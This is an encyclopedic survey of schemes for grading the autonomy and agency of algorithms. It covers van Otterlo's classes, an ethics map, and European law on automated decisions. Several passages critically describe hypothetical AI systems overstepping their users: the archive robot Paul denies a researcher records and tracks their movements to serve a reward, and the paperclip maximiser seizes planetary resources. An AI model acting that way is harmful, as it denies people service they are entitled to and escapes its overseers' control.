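# Levels of autonomy and agency in algorithmic systems

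## Autonomy, agency and the idea of levels

Levels of autonomy and agency classify algorithms, and the machines that run them, by how much they do without a person and how far they can act on the world. Engineers have long used them to decide how much of an operator's job to automate. Carmakers and road regulators use them for self-driving vehicles. In the past few years, researchers have also proposed several schemes for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions in an environment, usually through tools such as a web browser. Some schemes cover a wider range of systems. For example, Martijn van Otterlo's five classes run from programs that extract information to a hypothetical superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between schemes arises because authors use the same word for different things.

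### The basic terms

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that turns an input into an output, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can run. Automation is when a machine carries out a function that a person used to perform. This is close to the wording of the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a US aviation design standard. In *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) quote a wider definition that also includes functions a person could conceivably perform. The wider definition covers work that people never did by hand, such as ranking the posts in millions of people's feeds.

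Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) stress that developers choose how autonomous a system is, because the same software can run unattended or stop for approval at every turn. They measure autonomy by how involved the user is, and the user may be another AI agent, so a program that constantly consults a second program can score low even when no person is involved.

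Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers usually define it as the capacity to act intentionally, which raises the question of whether software has intentions. Feng and colleagues avoid this question by using "intention" to mean any impetus for action. Capability is how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle. A chess program, for example, can be extremely capable with almost no generality.

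Feng and colleagues use two example programs to distinguish autonomy from agency. The first has high autonomy but low agency, because it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, but can only call a calculator. The second is an assistant with many tools (suppose it can browse, write files and send email) that asks its user before each step, which gives it high agency but low autonomy. Capability is separate from both. The assistant may do well on every benchmark and still have to ask, while a fairly weak program can safely run alone if its task is simple enough.

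Autonomy and agency are distinct, but they can constrain each other. Safin and Balta (2026) study software for public administration and other regulated work. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, they point out that people who have stepped back from a system have less chance to correct its errors, so a designer who raises autonomy has to cut agency back to what the model can handle by itself. Their example of a workable, highly autonomous system is a program that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot change official records. They also treat agency as relative to the task, so an extra tool increases agency only if it widens what the system can accomplish in that task. They count whether an action can be undone as part of agency, and whether someone must approve it first as part of autonomy.

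Some researchers do not fully separate autonomy from agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four components of agency, alongside the power to affect an environment, the complexity of goals and generality. On that view, the assistant that has to ask is to that extent less of an agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the terms almost interchangeably because autonomy was the only component of agency that its experiments varied.

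An older textbook usage causes more confusion. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock built to change time zones on the date its maker knew the owner would fly to Australia. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker. In a footnote they acknowledge the everyday sense, "not under the immediate control of a human", and describe their own as stronger. It is better treated as a different property, since a thermostat in an empty house can run for years unattended without learning anything, and a learning program can be under constant supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found many authors still relying on the textbook sense, so readers of this literature have to check which sense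 of "autonomy" is meant.

### Agents and mere programs

Russell and Norvig also proposed a definition of an agent that later authors often use. They define an agent as anything that can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program has input and output data. A table that pairs every possible history of perceptions with an action would completely describe an agent's behaviour. For chess, the table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, so nobody could build an agent that way. The definition covers only a system's inputs and outputs and does not specify how the system works internally.

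Nearly everything fits Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. They accept a clock as a degenerate agent, one that perceives nothing. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a hand-held calculator as choosing to display "4" after someone keys in 2 + 2, but comments that such an analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Russell and Norvig did not see this breadth as a problem, because they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

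In 1996, Franklin and Graesser tried to distinguish agents from other programs. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, they collected the definitions then in circulation and tested several against a payroll program. Russell and Norvig's definition makes the payroll program an agent, along with every other program, if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Pattie Maes's definition required the pursuit of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, and Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether that excluded the payroll program. IBM's definition required some degree of independence, which a payroll program might have if it called itself on a certain day of each month. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings added an ability to communicate, but a payroll program with a graphical interface does that in a loose sense. José Brustoloni's definition required action in the real world, which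 excluded all software, including the payroll program.

Franklin and Graesser propose that an autonomous agent is situated in an environment and is part of it, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects through its actions what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand usually fails for the same reasons, though one that monitored typing and corrected errors as they occurred might qualify.

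The test sorts these cases, but a thermostat also passes it, as Franklin and Graesser admit, and so does a bacterium. A robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light. Their oddest case is an agent whose only drive is to do as George tells it, so it consults him and then obeys. Because obeying George is its own agenda, it counts as autonomous, if only at the fuzzy edge of the definition. This agent is much like the assistant that asks before each step, yet the test classifies it the same way as a program that no one supervises. The test is therefore of little help in deciding how closely to watch a system. Franklin and Graesser thought the class of agents was too large to be useful, and divided it by further properties such as learning, mobility and communication.

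They had also placed humans at the high end of being an agent and the thermostat at the low end, so they already treated agency as a matter of degree. Thirty years on, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition. They instead use "agenticness", the degree to which a system shows the characteristics people associate with agents, and collect ways of measuring it along five dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for grading on practical grounds. Without it, a regulator has to hold very different systems to one standard, and will either restrict some needlessly or leave gaps in the oversight of others.

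### Scales, types and profiles

Levels are ordered, so a system at level 4 must have more of some property than a system at level 3, and that property must be the same at every level. A level must also apply to a definite unit, whether a model, a finished product, one function of that product, or a single task. The order does not show how far apart the levels are. The step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2, so an average of levels means very little.

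Safin and Balta's scale of agency shows how hard it is to keep to one criterion. At level 1 a system only reasons over text that someone supplies. Level 2 adds safe local tools, level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources, level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft case note, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing. The lower levels differ in how far the system reaches, but level 5 differs from level 4 in how hard the system's actions are to undo. Safin and Balta describe the levels as cumulative, with each typically including those below. But a program that can pay invoices and cannot look anything up would be at level 5 by its strongest capability while lacking level 3. Most real systems may still fit the levels well enough for the scale to be useful.

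The unit that a level describes is just as easy to lose track of. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can differ greatly as an agent depending on its environment and the tools a developer attaches to it, so a level for "the model" may not describe any actual product. Safin and Balta consider autonomy at single steps in a workflow. A compulsory pause for human approval lowers autonomy only at that step. Software that stops and requests help when its confidence falls below a threshold runs at high autonomy on ordinary cases and lower autonomy on unusual ones.

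Dividing systems into types requires fewer assumptions than dividing them into levels, because types differ in kind and need not be ranked. Franklin and Graesser's family tree, for example, divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones and, further down, separates task-specific software agents from entertainment agents and viruses.

A profile keeps several scores side by side without adding them up. The philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed an "agency profile" of this sort, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes its criteria as including goal-directedness and autonomy. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, and it leaves some pairs of systems unranked. The unattended calculator, for example,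 scores higher than the assistant on autonomy but lower on agency, so neither ranks above the other. To get a single ranking, someone has to decide how to weigh autonomy against agency. Measuring the two programs cannot settle this, because the weighting depends on what the person doing the ranking is worried about.

### What the schemes try to find out

Designers of these schemes start from different questions. Van Otterlo asks what the algorithm does. Automation researchers have mostly asked whether the person or the computer decides. Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce a scale that runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Levels for self-driving cars depend largely on the fallback, meaning what happens, and who must act, when the automated system can no longer cope. Other authors grade how strongly a system pursues goals, or how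 its performance compares with that of skilled adults. These questions have different answers for the calculator and the assistant.

| Question | Unattended calculator | Assistant that asks first |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Works out sums | Browses, writes files, sends email |
| Who decides? | The program, within arithmetic | The user, at each step |
| Who must step in when it cannot cope? | Whoever notices the wrong result | The user, who is already there |
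| How goal-directed is it? | Barely; it repeats one operation | More so; it pursues a task through several steps |
| How capable is it? | Very, at one task | Variably, at many tasks |

Lassiter and Bent distinguish three kinds of autonomy levels: those based on which tasks the system performs alone, those based on the role the AI plays, and those based on the role left to the user, as in Feng and colleagues' scheme. A system may move up a scale of tasks simply because its model has improved and needs less help, but its level on a scale of user roles changes only when a developer changes how much the user has to do.

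### Duties, blame and permission

"Agent" can also mean someone who acts in place of another with permission, as an attorney does, a meaning Franklin and Graesser also noted. The law of agency, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recount, covers how far such a person's authority extends, what loyalty they owe the client and when they may delegate. It presupposes an agent who can owe duties. Fining a program would serve no purpose, so a court that wants to assign blame has to look for a person or company, such as the developer, the business that deployed the software or the official who relied on it.

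Autonomy makes it harder to identify who is responsible for a decision. According to Safin and Balta, the chain of responsibility that links a decision to a person gets longer and harder to follow as software acts more independently. Audit trails also become harder to keep, and errors harder to reverse before they spread. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system many policymakers use, maintains that the chain always leads back to a human. It holds that a system's objectives can be traced to the person who began its development, even when the system forms its own sub-objectives. Identifying that person does not settle whether they should be liable for what the software does now, since they may have sold it years earlier.

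Lawmakers can also act beforehand, through permission, and the distinction between agency and autonomy is useful here. Safin and Balta note that rules limit agency by restricting which data and systems software may reach, as the European Union's data protection regulation does for personal data, and limit autonomy by reserving some decisions for people. The EU's AI Act limits autonomy by requiring human oversight of high-risk applications. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, which amounts to a profile. Because a duty either applies or does not, a legislature that starts with a profile still has to decide where to put the threshold, which is another form of the yes-or-no question that Franklin and Graesser could not settle.

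Levels of automation also do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. David Kaber of North Carolina State University lists this among the criticisms of levels in a paper that EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises. Levels describe what the machine does and what the human does, so a statute that uses them has to name separately the person who is legally responsible for the result.

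## Van Otterlo's five classes of algorithms

Martijn van Otterlo, an AI researcher, devised a five-class scheme for a course he taught on the ethics of algorithms. The classes are algorithms that infer and search, algorithms that learn, algorithms that optimise, algorithms with a physical form, and superintelligence. He presented the scheme to archivists in *From Intended Archivists to Intentional Algivists* (van Otterlo, 2017), a chapter in *Archives in liquid times*. An "algivist" is his word for an algorithm that does an archivist's job. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (van Otterlo, 2018) contains his fullest account. A shorter paper, *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (van Otterlo, 2018), covers only inference, learning and optimisation.

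Van Otterlo classifies algorithms by what they can do, in terms that a non-specialist would understand. He calls this their level of agency or autonomy, using the two words interchangeably. He defines agency as the capacity or state of acting or exerting power, with no mention of a goal. He illustrates the idea by comparing a spreadsheet that someone runs by hand with a hospital care robot and a fully automated trading program, which both act on data without much human interference. However, he defines the classes by operation, body and intelligence, not by how closely a person supervises the system.

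### The map of ethical concerns

The classes complement a map of ethical concerns that Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues published in 2016. The map has three stages: an algorithm turns data into evidence, such as a prediction or a score; the evidence triggers an action; and someone then has to work out who is responsible for the result. In Van Otterlo's example, a bank's program turns an applicant's personal data into a credit score of 12, which leads to the approval of a mortgage. Responsibility is hard to assign because the outcome also depends on banking rules, a human operator and perhaps other decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify six concerns, each leading to particular ethical problems.

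| Concern | What goes wrong | Problem it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The conclusion is only probable, as when a program rates someone 43.4 per cent likely to be a terrorist | Unjustified actions |
| Inscrutable evidence | People cannot inspect or follow how the data led to the conclusion, as with a no-fly list | Opacity |
| Misguided evidence | The data are incomplete or unreliable | Bias |
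| Unfair outcomes | The action treats some groups worse than others | Discrimination |
| Transformative effects | The algorithm changes how people see the world and what they do | Less freedom to make one's own choices; less control over personal information |
| Traceability | It is hard to find out how and why a harm came about | Unclear moral responsibility |

In the map, "autonomy" means the freedom to make one's own choices, and it belongs to the people an algorithm affects, not to the algorithm.

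Two versions of an insurance rule show how inscrutable evidence differs from an unfair outcome. In van Otterlo's example, a program refuses life insurance to every woman over 60. The rule discriminates, and anyone who reads the code can see that. A second program multiplies some function of the applicant's sex by some function of their age, and refuses cover if the result is above 3.78. If it turns down exactly the same people, the outcome is just as unfair, but a reader can't tell without knowing what the two functions do and why the threshold is 3.78. If the program learned these from data, the reader would also have to examine the data and the training.

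Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, from the research group that made the map, updated it in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers, and reviewed 118 of them in full. They still considered the map "a fruitful framework", and their review adds detail to several of the concerns. Larger datasets can still give inconclusive evidence because they contain more chance correlations, and they can also carry long-standing inequalities. Algorithms can be opaque because they keep changing, as well as because they are complex. Google continually revises its search algorithm, for example, so whatever outsiders learn about it soon goes out of date. Publishing how an algorithm works also allows people with the right skills to game it.

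Tsamados and colleagues use "autonomous" in another sense, for systems whose outputs are induced from data. This is close to the sense in Russell and Norvig's textbook, where autonomy depends on learning from experience.

### What each class does

An inference algorithm computes answers from existing data. Van Otterlo's examples include database queries, search engines, translation, chatbots, voice assistants, and programs that interpret sound and images, such as the software that helped Google's self-driving cars recognise children in Halloween costumes as pedestrians. Privacy is his main concern with this class because more complex inference algorithms can extract more from the same data. He quotes Warner and Stone, who wrote in 1970 that people still had some privacy because Big Brother had trouble scanning all his files at once. Programs that can link a face to a name, and the name to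 recent posts, largely remove that difficulty.

Search also affects what people learn. Nobody could read all the results, so a search engine has to rank them, and most users see only the top ones. The word "Ajax" could refer to a football club, a programming technique or a figure from Greek myth, and the engine uses information about the person and their earlier searches to pick a meaning. A voice assistant narrows the choice further, because it reads out a single answer instead of offering a list of links. On the map, these are transformative effects. The ranking is also opaque, because the companies keep their methods secret.

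Learning algorithms find general patterns in data and use them to predict things that are not in the data. Examples include image classifiers and programs that profile customers to recommend films. These algorithms may predict something a person never disclosed, so withholding information is no longer enough to keep it private. Van Otterlo cites a study by Kosinski and colleagues in which a program predicted from people's Facebook likes whether they were gay or Muslim.

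Learning makes all three concerns about evidence more serious. The predictions are statistical, so they can be right on average but wrong about an individual. Gaps in the data cause bias, which can shift as new data come in. The most powerful methods, such as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), produce models that even specialists struggle to inspect. Van Otterlo also expects learning to shift people's work from programming a system's behaviour towards training it.

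Optimisation algorithms look for the actions with the best expected results. They rely on a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. An advertising program, for example, might get one point each time a visitor clicks. To find an action's expected reward, the algorithm multiplies the reward for each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Van Otterlo works through a deliberately absurd example in which an agent can bake a cake or kill three people, and each is equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking earns 1 point if it is ethical and killing earns 3, so baking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing has one of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the agent first asks which is ethical, it can do whichever turns out to be right, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Asking is therefore the best policy in this example, where it carries no penalty. If the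 agent lost more than half a point by asking, killing without asking would have the highest expected reward.

Whoever sets the rewards therefore has great power. In another of van Otterlo's examples, a car must either hit a wall and kill its passenger or drive into three pedestrians and a baby. The passenger's death counts as −30, each pedestrian's as −10 and the baby's as −20. Driving on would score −50 and hitting the wall −30, so the car hits the wall. If the manufacturer instead set its customer's death at −60, the same program would drive into the pedestrians and the baby.

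Many optimisation algorithms also experiment. The advertising program can show different people different advertisements, record the clicks and adjust. Netflix mixes some fairly random suggestions in with the personal ones to see what happens. Van Otterlo considers AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion at the board game Go, typical of this class because it combines reasoning, learning and optimisation. He finds that all the concerns on the map apply to optimisation, the transformative effects most of all, since rewards and rankings influence what people do. People often do not know they are part of an experiment, and he asks whether this calls for a new form of informed consent.

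The physical class contains robots and the internet of things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. Van Otterlo imagines a car, a refrigerator and a microwave that work together to have dinner hot when their owner gets home. Physical systems can injure people directly, and their sensors can collect data where people do not expect it. For example, the Cayla doll, a toy that talks with children, could send what the children said to its manufacturer's servers. People also credit robots that look human with mental abilities they do not have, a mistake Richards and Smart call the android fallacy. Van Otterlo considers today's robots to be still tools and holds their human operators responsible when something goes wrong.

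Van Otterlo says least about superintelligence, by which he means algorithms that surpass human intelligence. He expects people to demand more moral behaviour from algorithms as they become more intelligent, until whether the algorithm itself is responsible becomes a serious question. He also retells Murray Shanahan's story of an AI that is given the task of maximising a small company's paperclip output and ends up colonising the planet for raw materials. This happens because someone made the AI's reward function too simple, so the story is as much about optimisation as about superintelligence.

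The concerns grow from class to class, but less neatly than the ordering suggests. Uncertainty and opacity increase sharply with learning, and influence over people's behaviour increases with optimisation. The threat to privacy extends from stored data to what a program can predict, and then to what sensors can pick up at home. Yet nearly all six concerns are already present in the lowest class. Van Otterlo writes that interpreting data raises all the concerns about evidence and actions, and the first insurance rule discriminates even though it involves no learning. The clearest new concern in the higher classes is physical injury, which has no separate place on the map.

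### An archive, class by class

An archive keeps records of lasting value that a person or organisation produced in the course of its affairs. Archivists select and arrange the records, but often describe them only by the box, so a catalogue may list the tax records of 2016 but not the individual papers. A search tool that compares a researcher's query with these descriptions is an inference algorithm. Its most likely fault is misguided evidence, because it will not find a letter that nobody described. If the archive scanned every page and let the tool read the text and recognise the faces, researchers could find the letter, but they could also find everyone mentioned in it. Van Otterlo cites a real case in which digitising a mass observation archive from the 1960s and 1970s created a privacy problem for the people it had recorded.

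The archive then lets the tool learn from researchers' requests, so it can suggest what each may want next. In a passage that van Otterlo quotes from a 1963 book, Don Swanson already imagined library users asking a machine for "the red book which I checked out last week". To make these suggestions, the tool has to store people's reading histories, which librarians used to treat as highly confidential, and it can predict interests that a researcher has not told anyone about. It may also work poorly for a historian with an unusual question, because it learned from people who asked about other things.

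Next, the managers give the tool a reward, such as one point for each publication that cites the archive, and let it vary which records it offers to whom. Van Otterlo has envisaged something similar for a public library, where experiments would show how to increase how many books people borrow. If well-known researchers publish more, the archive's tool might begin to favour them, even though nobody had programmed it to discriminate. A student who got poorer results would probably never learn why, or even that other people were getting better ones.

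The robot comes from a story that van Otterlo uses to introduce his machine archivists. An assistant professor visits an archive to read paper documents about a company called Mindbook, and the robot, Paul, directs the professor to 16 boxes. Another five are off limits. A second researcher with much better citation and social media scores has a similar question, and Paul estimates that the documents will have more impact if that researcher publishes alone. Paul has also predicted, from the professor's diary, energy levels and the coming weather, that the professor won't put in enough hours. Sensors track the professor's every move among the documents, and advertisements appear on the walls.

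Paul refuses the professor the five boxes because of a reward function, and a program without a body could have done so just as easily. Paul's body provides the sensors and the control of the room. So the story illustrates the dangers of optimisation better than those of robots. It also shows how a machine can follow a professional rule and defeat its purpose. According to van Otterlo, the ethical code of the Society of American Archivists tells archivists to inform users about parallel research on the same materials. The professor learns of the other researcher only as the reason for being turned away.

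Van Otterlo proposes to prevent such behaviour by writing archivists' codes of ethics into the software as explicit rules and letting the machine learn the details from experience. He uses the term "documentalist singularity" for the moment when machines take over all the core tasks of archivists and librarians, and notes that it would not require a general superintelligence.

The archival theorist Eric Ketelaar objected to van Otterlo's stress on archivists as gatekeepers. In an interview that Glaudemans, Jonker and Smit (2017) published as *Beyond the traditional bounderies of archival theory*, he called this view of the profession incomplete, to say the least. He also argued that rules on access are political choices. The idea that archives should be open to anyone is only about 200 years old, and a program that enforces it enforces one society's view. He added that human decisions are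 in a way hidden too. The objection about gatekeepers is a little unfair, since van Otterlo also describes archivists as helping users find things. The objection about politics affects van Otterlo's remedy more than his classes, and he partly concedes it by listing which code to choose, and who should choose it, as open questions.

### What machines could not do in 2017

Several of van Otterlo's remarks about the limits of machines are now out of date. He wrote that deep understanding of texts was still difficult for algorithms because it depends on common sense. One of his examples was the question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, which people answer by thinking about the length of its legs. Another was a Winograd schema, a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared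 violence", "they" refers to the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Language models now routinely answer both kinds of question. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) opens with a woman in a café talking to a chatbot, an old friend that reassured her when she lost her job, and describes much of the scene as ordinary.

Van Otterlo also argued that typical learning methods could not represent the rich, structured knowledge of a field such as archives, so he used a logic-based programming language instead. A language model can now read an archivists' code of ethics as ordinary text and apply it to a case. A good deal of this improvement comes from scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports consistent gains in capability from larger networks, more data and more computation while the model is running. Van Otterlo's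 other reason for using logic still holds, because people can read and check an explicit rule but cannot yet reliably do the same with what a network has learned.

His view that self-driving cars could not yet fully cope with the physical world needs qualifying too, now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though only within set areas. His observation that the few robots in people's homes were vacuum cleaners holds up better. Van Otterlo thought that automation had hardly begun in archives and would take longer there than in libraries, because each collection is so different. Ketelaar likewise expected change to come more slowly than most people thought. Software that can read and summarise documents makes it easier to describe unique records, but someone still has to know which office they came from and what they mean together.

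Such judgments can quickly prove wrong. *Ethics and the value(s) of Artificial Intelligence* (van Otterlo, 2018) notes that AlphaGo beat the human Go champion in 2016, when AI experts had expected this to take at least another decade.

None of this progress moves an algorithm to a different class, since capability determines the class only at the highest level. A translation program that is far better than its 2017 predecessor is still an inference algorithm, because it still computes an answer from the text it is given.

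### Problems with the order

Van Otterlo describes the classes as only partially ordered, by how complex their operations are in human terms. He does not say which pairs are unranked, and his diagram stacks all five classes in a single column. The first three classes differ in what the algorithm does with data, while the physical class depends on whether the system has a body and superintelligence depends on how capable it is. Ranking the classes from the bottom of the column to the top would therefore place a robot vacuum cleaner, or even a thermometer with a network connection, above AlphaGo.

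Later in 2018, Van Otterlo changed the order. In the revised list, inference algorithms are descriptive, learning algorithms predictive and optimisation algorithms prescriptive. Superintelligence comes fourth, and physical algorithms form a fifth class outside the ranking. This removes most of the problem with the vacuum cleaner, which no longer ranks above AlphaGo just because it has a body. A two-part profile that recorded body and operation separately would be even more consistent. AlphaGo would then be an optimiser without a body, and a simple vacuum cleaner would be a physical system that does little more than sense and react.

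The boundaries between inference, learning and optimisation are also blurred. Van Otterlo acknowledges that learning algorithms are typically adaptive versions of inference algorithms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats learning as a form of optimisation, since it means finding a function that does well on a training objective. On this view, planning and reasoning are optimisation problems too, because they involve searching a vast number of possibilities for the best strategy or explanation. Distinguishing training from use may keep the classes separate. A spam filter minimises its errors during training and may then stay fixed, whereas an advertising program keeps experimenting on its users. Van Otterlo's worries about optimisation mostly concern programs that keep experimenting.

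Present-day language models are harder to place, because their class depends on whether one looks at their training, their answers or the product built around them. They learn from enormous amounts of text, mainly through two training objectives that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes: predicting how a text continues, and giving answers that human raters will like. The first fits the learning class, and the second looks like optimisation for a reward. The finished model computes its answers from the text it receives, much like the chatbots van Otterlo placed under inference. Developers can also connect the same model to a robot.

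An algorithm's class is also a poor guide to its autonomy, meaning how much it operates without human involvement. An insurer can let the rule about women over 60 reject applicants with nobody checking, while a hospital may have a nurse watch its care robot all day. The rule is in the lowest class and the robot is near the top. Feng and colleagues point out that developers choose how autonomous a system is. This applies to every class below superintelligence, and perhaps to that one as well.

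The best reply to these criticisms is that the scheme was built to reveal ethical concerns. Van Otterlo recommends using the classes together with the map to find potential problems, and overlap between the classes does little harm there. An archive that uses a language model can go through the concerns for inference, learning and optimisation in turn. It also matters little that a vacuum cleaner ranks above AlphaGo. A designer who recognises that the cleaner is a physical system has reason to check whether someone could trip over it and who can see its map of the house, and neither issue arises with a program that plays Go.

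Even as a checklist, the map is incomplete. It starts from data that become evidence for a decision, but the chatbot in the café makes no decision about the woman. The chatbot once became forgetful and shallow, until somebody fixed it. Her reliance on it might count as a transformative effect, but the map gives little help in working out what she is owed when the software changes. *The Ethics of Generative AI* instead begins with the technical features that make generative systems distinctive.

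The reply also does not justify treating the classes as levels and imposing stricter duties on higher ones. A lawmaker who did that would regulate the vacuum cleaner more heavily than the insurance rule, although the rule can deny thousands of people cover. European data protection law avoids this mistake because its main restriction on automated decisions depends on how seriously a decision affects someone, not on the class of algorithm.

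## Automated decisions about people in European law

The main rule on automated decisions in European data protection law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers any software that processes personal data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. A program that scores loan applicants may therefore have to comply with both, while a simpler one that does the same job may fall under Article 22 alone.

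### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of other significant effects.

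The word "solely" makes this partly a test of autonomy, because the answer depends on how far a person was involved. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities say that the involvement must be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who approves every result without checking it does not meet this standard. The test does not depend on the technique used, so an unchecked refusal under van Otterlo's rule about women over 60 would count as solely automated, just like one made by a neural network.

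A fully automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

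Article 22 is worded as a right, so it was unclear whether people had to object before it protected them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice has held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave that answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit reference agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency told her the score and described its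 method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

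The Court's main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but would generally not have it. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did.

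The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the refusal. It also makes the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank rejects everyone who scores below a threshold, while another has a loan officer weigh the score against payslips and savings. The same score would count as an automated decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. The agency may not be able to find out reliably how each bank uses the score, and the Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on it for it to count as a decision. Still, if the Court had ruled the other way, the agency and the bank could have divided a decision between them so that neither had to explain it.

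### Attempts to change the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the planned change to Article 22 would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

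The member states, whose governments negotiate in the Council, were less keen. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from March, EDRi welcomed a Council text that seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restates the right not to be subject to such decisions but appears to loosen the exception for contracts. A company could rely on the exception even if a human could have taken the same decision, though if several automated methods worked equally well, it should choose the least intrusive. A person could take nearly any lending decision, so lenders could hardly ever use the exception if that possibility ruled it out.

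The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) lists the main points, such as keeping the existing definition of personal data, and Article 22 is not among them. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by 23 November, when *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball) reported that the responsible commissioner hoped Parliament would settle its position in early 2027. Article 22 is therefore unchanged as of December 2026.

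### The SyRI judgment

Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from different agencies, compared them with a risk model and reported people who seemed worth investigating. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, found it hard to think of any personal data that the system could not process.

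Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the State, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Rotterdam and some other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

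The parties disagreed about whether SyRI was self-learning. According to a summary from the University of Antwerp, the claimants thought this mattered because a self-learning program can reinforce its own errors. If inspectors investigate members of a minority more often, they will find more fraud among them, and a program that learns from the results will treat membership of that minority as a sign of risk. The State denied that SyRI used self-learning techniques.

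The court could not check this, because the government had neither published the risk model and its indicators nor given them to the judges. It concluded that SyRI did not at that time involve deep learning or data mining, but that the legislation allowed both. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* attributes this to the agencies' ability to adjust the risk models over time. The judges therefore assessed what the law allowed as well as what the program did.

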